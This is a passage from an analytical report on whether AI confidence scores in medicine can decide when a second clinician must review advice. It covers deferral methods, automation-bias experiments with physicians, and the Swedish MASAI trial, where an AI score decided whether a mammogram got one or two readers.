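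On one set of questions, this raised the chance that a right answer got a higher score than a wrong one from 63 to 93 percent for Google's MedGemma. Random scores would give 50 percent. A rival method had a much smaller calibration gap on the same questions, 5 points against 18, but it gave right answers higher scores than wrong ones only 69 percent of the time. It kept most scores close to the model's average accuracy, which made the gap small but is of little use for deciding which answers to check.

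On the hardest questions, no method ranked right answers above wrong ones noticeably better than chance. Before retraining, MedGemma got 24 percent of these questions right, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 66 points.

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models on explaining radiology findings to patients. The correlation between the models' stated certainty and their accuracy was at most 0.124, where 1 would be perfect, and they presented 88.4 percent of their most serious errors with high confidence. A score this weak cannot support either trigger, because checking the confident answers or the unsure ones would be close to checking a random sample.

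### Running the model five times

Repeating a run helps when a model's errors vary between runs. If the model has an 80 percent chance of being right on every case, and the runs are independent, at least three of five runs will be right 94 percent of the time. But if the model always gets the same 20 percent of cases wrong, five runs are no more accurate than one, and their agreement makes the wrong answers look safe. Agreement between two checkers is misleading in the same way when both miss the same errors.

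Qiu and colleagues' cases include both unstable and stable errors. Running the model five times raised accuracy on abdominal pain because many of the errors were unstable, like the gallbladder diagnosis. On liver records, the model repeated the same errors across runs. In VivaBench, the small model got 31 of 225 cases wrong in all five runs. In 23 of them it gave five different wrong answers, so low agreement should flag those cases. One of the patients had tuberculosis of the central nervous system, and in three runs the model found a positive tuberculosis test but still diagnosed something else.

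*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* also measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers. Even the best models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident on its questions. Agreement is more useful for showing that a model's answers to a case are unstable than as a reason to skip a review.

Checking a model's work against an outside standard can catch some errors that the model repeats. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate each step towards a diagnosis against clinical guidelines. A statistical model then used past cases with known answers to turn the ratings into a probability that the diagnosis was right.

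In one example, a patient's history fits the guideline for diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel wall, but the physical examination does not, and confidence drops to 50 percent. Confidence rises again after the blood tests and a CT scan. When the result is uncertain, the software checks more guidelines and evaluates competing diagnoses.

On cases of three diseases, this method ranked a right diagnosis above a wrong one more than 94 percent of the time. Without the guidelines, the ratings did not reliably separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. The test favoured the method because all three diseases have established guidelines. The method would have less information to use for a patient whose condition no guideline describes well.

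### Overrides that no clinician made

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, by Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, is another test on stored cases, though it looks like a study of clinicians. A language model generated diagnoses from 6,689 old hospital records, and a formula, rather than clinicians, decided which ones to "override". The override rate was 99.3 percent for diagnoses with 70 to 79 percent confidence, 48.1 percent for those with 80 to 89 percent, and 1.7 percent for those with 90 to 99 percent.

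The formula adds three weighted values: the model's stated confidence, the similarity between the AI's diagnosis and the one in the patient's record, and a length score that is highest for diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. The weights depend on the model's own rating of how clear its explanation is. For a moderately clear explanation they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the formula overrides any diagnosis with a total below 0.65.

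The formula can accept a diagnosis that has almost nothing in common with the documented one. For a diagnosis of suitable length with a similarity of 0.1, a confidence value of 0.95 gives a total of 0.57 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.70, and the formula accepts it. A confidence value of 0.75 lowers the total to 0.58, and the formula overrides the diagnosis. Overrides become rarer as confidence rises because confidence has so much weight in the formula. The formula also requires the documented diagnosis, which nobody has when deciding whether to accept the AI's advice.

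The 1.7 percent figure is therefore not evidence for the earlier suggestion that clinicians do not override confident advice. Adjusting the settings reduced overall overrides from 87.6 to 33.3 percent, a fall that Yu and colleagues link to greater trust.

The printed counts also conflict. Yu and colleagues give 390 overrides among the 2,298 diagnoses in the top band, which would be 17 percent. The percentage is probably right and the count a misprint, because the two lower bands account for 2,187 of the 2,227 overrides. That leaves 40 in the top band, or 1.7 percent.

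The study shows that an 80 percent cut-off might separate few diagnoses from the rest. Only 148 of the 6,689 diagnoses had a stated confidence below 80 percent, so the cut-off would have put about 98 percent of all diagnoses in the same tier. Yu and colleagues do not report how many diagnoses in each confidence band were right.

### Learning when to defer

All of these signals estimate whether the AI is right. But deferring a case to a clinician reduces errors only if the clinician is more likely to be right than the AI. If the AI is right on 80 percent of some type of case and clinicians on 70 percent, sending those cases to clinicians adds errors. Learned deferral accounts for this by training a second model on past cases for which the AI's output, the clinician's answer and the truth are all known.

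The best-known example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) introduced for medical images. It learns which scores from an existing AI model mean the AI should be relied on and which mean the image should go to a clinician. On a large set of UK mammograms, it produced 25 percent fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66 percent. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that it also needed fewer human reads than single reading. Google DeepMind describes the medical settings as hypothetical, since CoDoC did not direct anyone's care.

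*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later extended the idea to liver scarring. The AI was better at recognising early scarring, and radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis. Combining them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7 to 92.0 percent.

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* also describes a language-model system by Strong and colleagues that gives the clinician reasons for and against a diagnosis when it defers. These reasons may help a clinician working alone, but a second signer should reach a view before reading them.

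In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) gave the software a third option, passing the case to a radiologist together with the AI's output. They tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had already read both with and without AI help.

| Who decides | Findings judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
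| Radiologists with AI help | 92.3% |
| Learned deferral, two options | 92.0% |
| Learned deferral, three options | 97.5% |

Deferral with two options did no better than the AI alone. The version with three options did much better while deferring 38 percent of cases, but it did just as well when its only input was the finding in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. It was selecting whom to rely on for each finding and did not need to identify difficult patients. A hospital could write much the same policy as a fixed rule for each type of task, without a confidence score.

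Sun and colleagues also combined the readings of up to 10 radiologists, so the test cannot show whether the software would suit any individual radiologist. They found gains on two larger sets of X-rays, but had to simulate both the AI's answers and the AI-assisted readings for those sets.

### What a hospital has to test on its own cases

The evidence score and five-run agreement sorted common acute cases best, and token probability was a better guide than stated confidence on exam questions. On the hardest cases, the signals tested sorted poorly or not at all. A hospital therefore has to find out which of its own cases are hard for the system.

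Published results may not transfer to other hospitals, because Qiu and colleagues' acute and abdominal pain cases, Zhang and colleagues' cases and Yu and colleagues' cases all came from the records of one Boston hospital. A hospital should therefore test on its own records, as they stood when someone had to make the decision. For the liver cases, Qiu and colleagues removed everything dated from the day of the biopsy or treatment onward, so that later findings could not reveal the answer.

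The hospital should first look at how the scores are spread. If nearly all of them are above 80 percent, or most share two or three values, the cut-off will not divide the cases usefully. The hospital should then count the errors on both sides of the cut-off, separately for each specialty and type of recommendation, because an overall figure could hide a department where the score does not work.

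A confidence score can flag wrong answers and still let too many through. The orthopaedic software built by Ali and colleagues accepted its answers on 72.3 percent of notes and deferred the rest. By the published figures, about 62 percent of its answers on the deferred notes were wrong, so most deferrals were warranted. But on 5,000 notes it would still have accepted more than 560 wrong answers. The hospital needs to count such errors and grade them by harm.

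Clinicians should also answer a sample of the deferred cases without seeing the AI's output. If they do no better than the AI, deferral only wastes time. The same sample would show whether a simple rule, such as sending every suspected fracture to a radiologist, works as well as the score.

Switching to a more capable model can also cause a cut-off chosen for the old scores to accept far more or far fewer cases than the hospital intended. When Qiu and colleagues used a larger model to rate the evidence, its scores bunched towards the middle of the scale. Scores have also shifted between versions of a mammography model.

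The better a confidence score separates correct diagnoses from wrong ones, the more errors reviewers will see in the cases it defers. In the acute cases, 31 percent of the diagnoses in the half meant for review were wrong. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the AI's diagnosis and reasoning from reviewers by default and showing them only the evidence and a warning that the case is unreliable. They did not test this display with clinicians.

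## Experiments on how clinicians use confidence scores and second opinions

The case for a second signature on confident advice depends on how much less carefully the first signer reads such advice. Tests on stored cases cannot measure this. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning clinicians to two groups, giving both the same wrong recommendation, telling one group that the AI is 60 percent confident and the other that it is 95 percent confident, and counting how many in each group accept it. None of the experiments described here did this. Some displayed a score that varied with the case, and others gave wrong advice with no score.

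### Advice that comes with a score

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images alone and ten with the AI's answer. In three further sets of ten, they also saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis and, in the last two sets, the location of the suspected tumour. The AI was right about 81 percent of the time. The study counted a top probability of 90 percent or more as high confidence.

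Compared with advice that had no score, low-confidence advice reduced agreement by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, and the clinicians took longer over it. High confidence raised agreement by 0.11 points and trust by 0.10 points, but both increases could be due to chance. These results don't support the abstract's claim that high scores substantially increased trust. The clearest effect was some extra caution when the AI's confidence was low. That caution may have come from the images, because images that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice and fatigue could also have affected the results.

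The accuracy results probably contain a misprint. Rezaeian and colleagues report that high confidence lowered accuracy by 1.5 points (p = 0.020) and that low confidence lowered it by 8.7 points (p = 0.675). A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. If both results were right, the second estimate would be about 30 times less precise than the first, whereas the two estimates are almost equally precise for trust, agreement and time. Swapping either the two effects or the two p-values would resolve the discrepancy. In the first case, high confidence would have lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, which would be a serious sign of over-reliance. In the second, low confidence would have caused that drop.

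Qazi and colleagues tested a different kind of score in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This rating averaged the scores from three language models of different families, so it did not depend on ChatGPT's self-assessment.

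The group with the extra cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence here that a displayed score can help a first signer, and it fits the first trigger, under which doubtful advice gets more scrutiny. The result doesn't show whether the rating or the benchmark figure helped, because the same physicians saw both. An overall score also can't show how carefully they read wrong advice marked green, which is the case the second trigger is for. If all three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the traffic light would make the wrong advice look safe.

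A much smaller study suggests that a score does not prevent over-reliance. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and its uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. That total includes both high-uncertainty and low-uncertainty predictions, so it doesn't show whether the low-uncertainty ones misled the experts more. The experts then read an explanation of why the model was uncertain. In four responses, the explanation made them more confident in the prediction because it matched their own doubts.

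Displays can also use different scales for the same uncertainty. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, showed 51 secondary school students an AI's readings of knee X-rays with a certainty figure of |2p − 1|, where p is the model's probability of arthritis. On this scale, a probability of 50 percent appears as 0 percent certainty, and a probability of 80 percent appears as 60 percent. A hospital that moved an 80 percent cut-off between the two scales would be applying a different rule, because 80 percent certainty stands for a probability of 90 percent.

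### Wrong advice without a score

Most experiments on automation bias vary whether the advice is correct but don't include confidence scores. In an early example, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms while showing them ratings they were told came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's rating was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments like this one as signals that need further testing.

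Training doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

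The physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those who received flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

Part of that gap is the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. Physicians who ignored every wrong recommendation would still lack the help that the other group got from correct ones. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how the physicians would have done with no advice. The mammogram experiment has the same problem because it compared wrong advice with correct advice.

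In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 GPs gave a baseline diagnosis and management plan for skin lesions, then answered again after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI. When the advice was right, correct diagnoses of everyday cases rose from 73.6 to 86.8 percent. When it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, as many GPs switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence in their decisions still rose by 5.7 points.

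Clinicians therefore accept a lot of wrong advice even when they see no confidence score, so hiding the score from the first signer would not solve over-reliance. These studies also can't support a cut-off of 80 percent or any other figure, because they did not compare confidence levels.

### Votes and second opinions

The closest test of several clinicians using the same AI comes from pathology. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, recruited 32 medical professionals, from students to specialists, at ten institutions. Participants searched 48 images of brain tumours for mitoses, dividing cells that help doctors grade a tumour. They searched first without AI and then, after a washout period, with it.

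Gu and colleagues measured reliance in two ways. Relative AI reliance is the percentage of the time that people switch to the AI's answer when their initial answer is wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the percentage of the time that people keep their initial answer when it is right and the AI is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second.

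Compared with one pathologist using the AI, majority votes of three pathologists raised relative AI reliance by about 9 percent and relative self-reliance by about 31 percent. The pathologists never met or discussed a case. The researchers randomly selected and combined their completed answers, so neither deference to a senior colleague nor social loafing affected the votes.

| Who decides | Marked cells that were real mitoses (precision) | Real mitoses that they marked (recall) |
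|---|---|---|
| One pathologist with AI | 82.4% | 81.7% |
| Majority of three pathologists with AI | 90.2% | 84.3% |

The images contained 88 mitoses, so these averages imply that one pathologist would mark about 72 of them plus 15 cells that were not mitoses, while a majority vote of three would mark about 74 mitoses and 8 other cells. Voting removed nearly half of the false marks but recovered only about two of the 16 missed mitoses. If three equally good pathologists missed mitoses independently, their majority would find about 91 percent. The actual figure was 84.3 percent, which suggests that they often missed the same ones. This may be because some mitoses are hard for anyone to see and all the pathologists had help from the same AI.

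Unlike a vote of three, a dual signature would count a cell only if both pathologists marked it. This would probably produce fewer false marks than one person working alone, but it would also miss more mitoses, since either pathologist could leave a cell out. Asking a third pathologist to settle disagreements avoids this. Gu and colleagues describe data-labelling projects in which two pathologists annotate images separately with AI help and a third joins only when they disagree. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as asking all three every time, but the third pathologist reviews fewer images.

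Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied what happens when one person makes the decision but sees a second opinion beside the AI's. In three randomised experiments, 428, 516 and 336 people recruited online judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The experiments did not test clinicians or medical decisions, so they can only suggest how doctors might behave.

When a second opinion was always shown, participants followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. In the first experiment, participants took longer and were more confident when they were right. The effects on reliance were larger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often. It made little difference whether participants believed the opinion came from a person or another AI.

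Lu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to second opinions that disagreed with the AI when the AI was right. Such disagreements can be common. If an AI is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a colleague answering independently is right on 80 percent of them, the colleague would disagree with the AI on 19 of the questions it got right and 4 of the 5 it got wrong. The AI would be right in most disagreements, and in a larger share of them as it improved. A decision-maker who always sided with the colleague when the two disagreed would lose 19 right answers and gain 4.

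In the third experiment, participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. The full group showed roughly the same trade-off as before. These results tentatively support letting a first signer request a second review below the cut-off. They are weak support for making such requests the only safeguard, and a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for one.

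### Deciding before seeing the AI

A second signer can be independent of the AI only if he reaches a view before seeing its output. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to work with them on diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using conventional resources such as reference websites, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the software also summarized where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

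| How the physicians worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |

The group that saw the AI first scored 3 points higher than the group that answered first, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group did 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

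The AI in this trial gave good advice. It scored 87 percent alone, so physicians who moved towards it usually improved. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors to test which order protects better against wrong advice, so the trial does not show whether everyone should see the AI first. A second signature is mainly meant to catch the AI's errors, and an order that raises the average score could still lead physicians to accept more of those errors.

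The trial also found that the AI's answers depended on whether it or the physician answered first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3 percent when the AI did. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but it could see the physician's answer. A hospital that wants two independent opinions must therefore also keep the clinician's answer from the AI. Otherwise the AI may repeat the first signer's opinion, and the agreement would look like independent confirmation.

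Cognitive forcing functions are designs that try to make users think before they accept advice, such as prompts that make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Lu and colleagues note that earlier experiments found these designs reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Gu and colleagues warn that such designs could make doctors averse to the AI, especially when time is short.

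Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they seldom changed a wrong answer when the AI was right. They switched in only 139 of 1,384 such cases, or 10 percent. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it in 487 of 569 cases, or 85.6 percent. The AI therefore misled them 82 times, while they missed 1,245 chances to correct a mistake. The study cannot show how much of their reluctance to switch came from answering first, because they may have distrusted the AI.

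The GPs in the skin lesion pilot had also answered before they saw advice, and they still gave up many correct answers. Committing to a correct answer first does not reliably keep people from abandoning it if they can freely revise it a moment later. The two studies differ in participants and AI advice, and the specialists may have had good reason to trust their own judgment more than the GPs did.

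Asking doctors to think about trust directly may not help either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians in Japan judged whether the AI deserved their trust in each case, and ten others worked without this step. Those who judged trust diagnosed 41.5 percent of cases correctly, compared with 46 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people. Their judgments about trust were right only 61.5 percent of the time. They diagnosed 54.5 percent of cases correctly when they had judged trust correctly and 20.8 percent when they had not, but this could be because some cases were easier both to diagnose and to judge.

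Commit-first review is practical in at least some settings. Radiologists in a large Swedish screening trial read each mammogram without the AI's marks and then looked again with any marks displayed, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). The trial did not compare this order with the reverse.

### What the second signer should see

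A second signer could start with the AI's output, the first signer's answer, both or neither. Hiding only the AI's output is a weak safeguard, because the first signer may already have accepted it. If the oncologist approves the AI's wrong carboplatin dose of 425 mg, the pharmacist sees the same dose with a colleague's approval. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. Those with less expertise in the task were particularly likely to agree with it.

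| What the second signer sees first | Closest experiment | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI output and another person's answer | Lu and colleagues | Less over-reliance, more under-reliance, similar accuracy |
| AI output only | Gu and colleagues | Combining separate answers helps, but people still miss some of the same things |
| Another person's answer only | *Do as AI say* | Wrong advice from a colleague is also persuasive |
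| Neither | First answers in Everett and colleagues | The AI cannot sway the answer, but average scores are lower |

None of these experiments tested a real second signer, who knows that someone has already approved the recommendation and who can block it. On this evidence, the safest approach for a high-stakes dose is to hide the AI's answer and the first signer's until the second signer has recorded their own. The second signer loses some of the help that a good AI provides, but the first signer has already had it.

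The comparison that can block the dose, as in the carboplatin example, should use the answer the pharmacist gave before seeing the AI's draft. Suppose a pharmacist working without the draft would get the right dose in 70 of 100 cases where the draft is wrong. If he then sees the draft, can change his answer freely and is swayed as much as the GPs were, he would be right in only 46. He can still change his mind after seeing the draft, but he should point to something in the patient's data that explains the change, such as a newer kidney result.

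Hiding the AI's output until clinicians have given their own answer will produce more disagreements, many of them over correct recommendations. The dermatologists' results suggest that some clinicians will defend a wrong first answer even after they see better advice, so a hospital should expect some correct recommendations to be vetoed. For lower-stakes recommendations, where an error is easy to reverse and the AI usually does better than the clinician, showing its output first may be better.

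The traffic-light trial suggests that the first signer may benefit from a confidence score that warns of doubtful advice, provided that the score comes from a source that can recognise the AI's errors. The second signer does not need the score to calculate a dose, so the software should hide it from him.

### Six cases in an hour and a year on the ward

The physicians in these trials worked through a handful of written cases, knew that researchers were watching, and could not harm a patient. In both trials by Qazi and colleagues, half of the recommendations that could mislead a physician were wrong. A hospital would switch off an AI with that error rate. When errors are rare, clinicians may become complacent or may learn which kinds of advice to distrust. A session of an hour or so can't show which of these happens, or whether clinicians start answering a commit-first prompt with whatever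 gets them to the next screen.

Written cases also present all the relevant facts at once. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies used static text or structured tasks, whereas physicians in a consultation form a view while still gathering information. An early AI suggestion could change which questions they ask. A second signer reading the notes later would then find good support for the AI's answer, because nobody had looked for evidence against it.

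One trial with real patients found less chatbot influence on physicians than the experiments might suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians who had help from a chatbot wrote different notes from those who did not. A classification program could not tell the two sets of notes apart better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's assessments. But the analysis did not count how often physicians accepted wrong advice, and a few dangerous errors would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

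Over-reliance is also harder to measure on a ward than in an experiment, because nobody has planted the errors. In the knee X-ray study, the measured benefit of AI help depended on who decided the correct answers. AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent when their answers were judged against the labels in a public database. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same 50 images and found 23 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, the students improved from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, which could be chance. The AI had learned from labels in the same database, so when a label missed a case of arthritis and the AI repeated the mistake, students who followed the AI were marked correct and those who spotted the arthritis were marked wrong. Baltay and colleagues caution that their panel members often disagreed and that the panel's grades may be no closer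 to the truth than the database labels.

A hospital faces the same risk if it treats the final signed order as correct. Every error that both signers approved would then count as good advice that they were right to follow. Blind review of a sample of signed orders could find some of those errors, but others might become clear only from the patient's outcome.

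## Breast screening trials that assign one or two readers by AI score

Breast screening has produced the closest thing to a large test of requiring two people when a score is above a cut-off. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. The radiologists' decisions were acted on, and researchers followed the women for at least two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

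This trial and others like it are mainly useful as evidence about tiering, because they show whether a score can identify the cases where a second reader is useful. They are weaker evidence about second signatures on treatment advice. A radiologist reading a mammogram decides only whether the woman should come back for more tests, and an unnecessary test usually does far less harm than a wrong dose of chemotherapy.

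### How two readers reach one decision

Most European screening programmes use double reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the woman is recalled for further tests. Of every 1,000 women in the study, about 118 had their images discussed at a conference, 42 were recalled, and 6 were found to have breast cancer.

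Double reading is in effect a dual signature on a normal result. The programme clears a woman straight away only if both radiologists find nothing suspicious. If either does, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her. In Germany, the conference dismissed almost two-thirds of the cases it discussed.

### What each score led to

The Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial took place at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes what happened in the AI group.

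1. Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The system's settings were meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start. After a first look at the images, the radiologist turned on the AI's marks, which highlighted suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more.
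4. For the 1 percent with the highest risk, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
5. Radiologists could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together.

The second reader in MASAI could see the first reader's assessment, which is normal practice in that part of Sweden. The second reading was therefore not an independent check, and the second reader was in much the same position as a nurse who hears "5 units" before looking at the syringe.

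Transpara's score measures disease risk, not confidence, and even a score of 10 is far from a certain sign of cancer. Lång and colleagues analysed the first 80,033 women and counted the cancers found at each level in the AI group.

| AI score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
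| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| Highest 1 percent (part of the 10s) | Two | 490 | 136 | 4 |

Screening found cancer in about 7 in 100 women with a score of 10, and in only 28 in 100 even in the highest 1 percent. A rule that required a second reader above an 80 percent risk of cancer would have covered very few women. MASAI's rule follows the logic of the first trigger because it assigns a second reader to the cases where "normal" is most likely to be wrong.

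The radiologists often overruled the AI. In the full trial, they recalled only 38.9 percent of the women in the highest-risk group, despite instructions to recall all but obvious false alarms. This was mostly reasonable, because most of these women did not have cancer. It also shows that experienced radiologists can resist an AI's strongest warnings in routine work, at least when they know how often the warnings are wrong.

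### Fewer readings and more cancers found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the final results, including the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

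| Outcome (95 percent confidence interval) | AI score decides: one or two readers | Two readers for everyone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | – |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | 5.0 (4.4 to 5.6) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% (2.0 to 2.2) | 1.9% (1.8 to 2.1) | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| False positives | 1.5% (1.4 to 1.6) | 1.4% (1.3 to 1.6) | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
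| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) | – |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | – |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only 7 more false positives. Radiologists did 48,444 fewer readings, which would save nearly 1,000 hours if a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume. Consensus meetings did not become noticeably more common, although the researchers had worried that radiologists reading alone would refer more cases.

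The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent compared with double reading, a limit the researchers had set in advance. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the result was narrowly within the limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The interval cancers in the AI group were less often large or aggressive, though Gommers and colleagues present those figures as descriptive only.

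Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. The AI group had 65 more known cancers, a larger difference than chance would usually produce between two randomly assigned groups of this size. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and that group had 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI had only brought forward cancers that would otherwise have appeared within two years, the group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers.

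Some of the remaining cancers might have been found at the next screening or later, in which case finding them early could help. Others might never have harmed the woman. Finding those is overdiagnosis, which also raises sensitivity because each one counts as a cancer that screening caught. Hernström and colleagues' findings offer some reassurance, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and each group had 3 low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the kind least likely to become dangerous. But as Sánchez notes, none of the trial's three reports included overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome.

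### What MASAI cannot show about the second reader

MASAI removed the second reader for women whose AI score was below 10 and kept both readers for women who scored 10. The trial therefore supports dropping a second check for low scores in a programme where everyone used to get one. It did not test the opposite change, such as adding a second signature to some orders in a hospital where each order now has one.

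The reader rule was also only one part of what the AI group received. Radiologists saw the scores and marks and were given the instruction about the highest-risk cases, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Removing a reader can save time, but is unlikely to explain the 76 additional cancers found, which more likely came from the scores and marks. To isolate the effect of the reader rule, researchers would have to give both groups the same scores and marks and vary only the number of readers.

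Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI scores, expecting them to look harder at examinations with high scores and raise fewer false alarms over those with low scores. The researchers conclude that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because false positives did not rise. But false positives can reveal only one kind of over-reliance, recalling a healthy woman because of the AI. Radiologists could also trust a low score and miss a cancer, which would show up in the interval cancer results. Those results are reassuring for this trial as a whole, though Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI more once it has a reputation for being safe.

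A rough calculation suggests why removing the second reader did so little harm. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about 9 percent of the cancers that double reading found in MASAI. If a second reader adds the same proportion at every score, the second readers of the 2,875 examinations with a score of 10 found about 18 extra cancers, or one for every 160 readings. Second readers of the 36,815 examinations with lower scores would have found three or four more, or one for every 11,000 readings. At 50 readings an hour, each extra cancer would take a radiologist about three hours to find among examinations with a score of 10 and more than 200 hours among those with lower scores.

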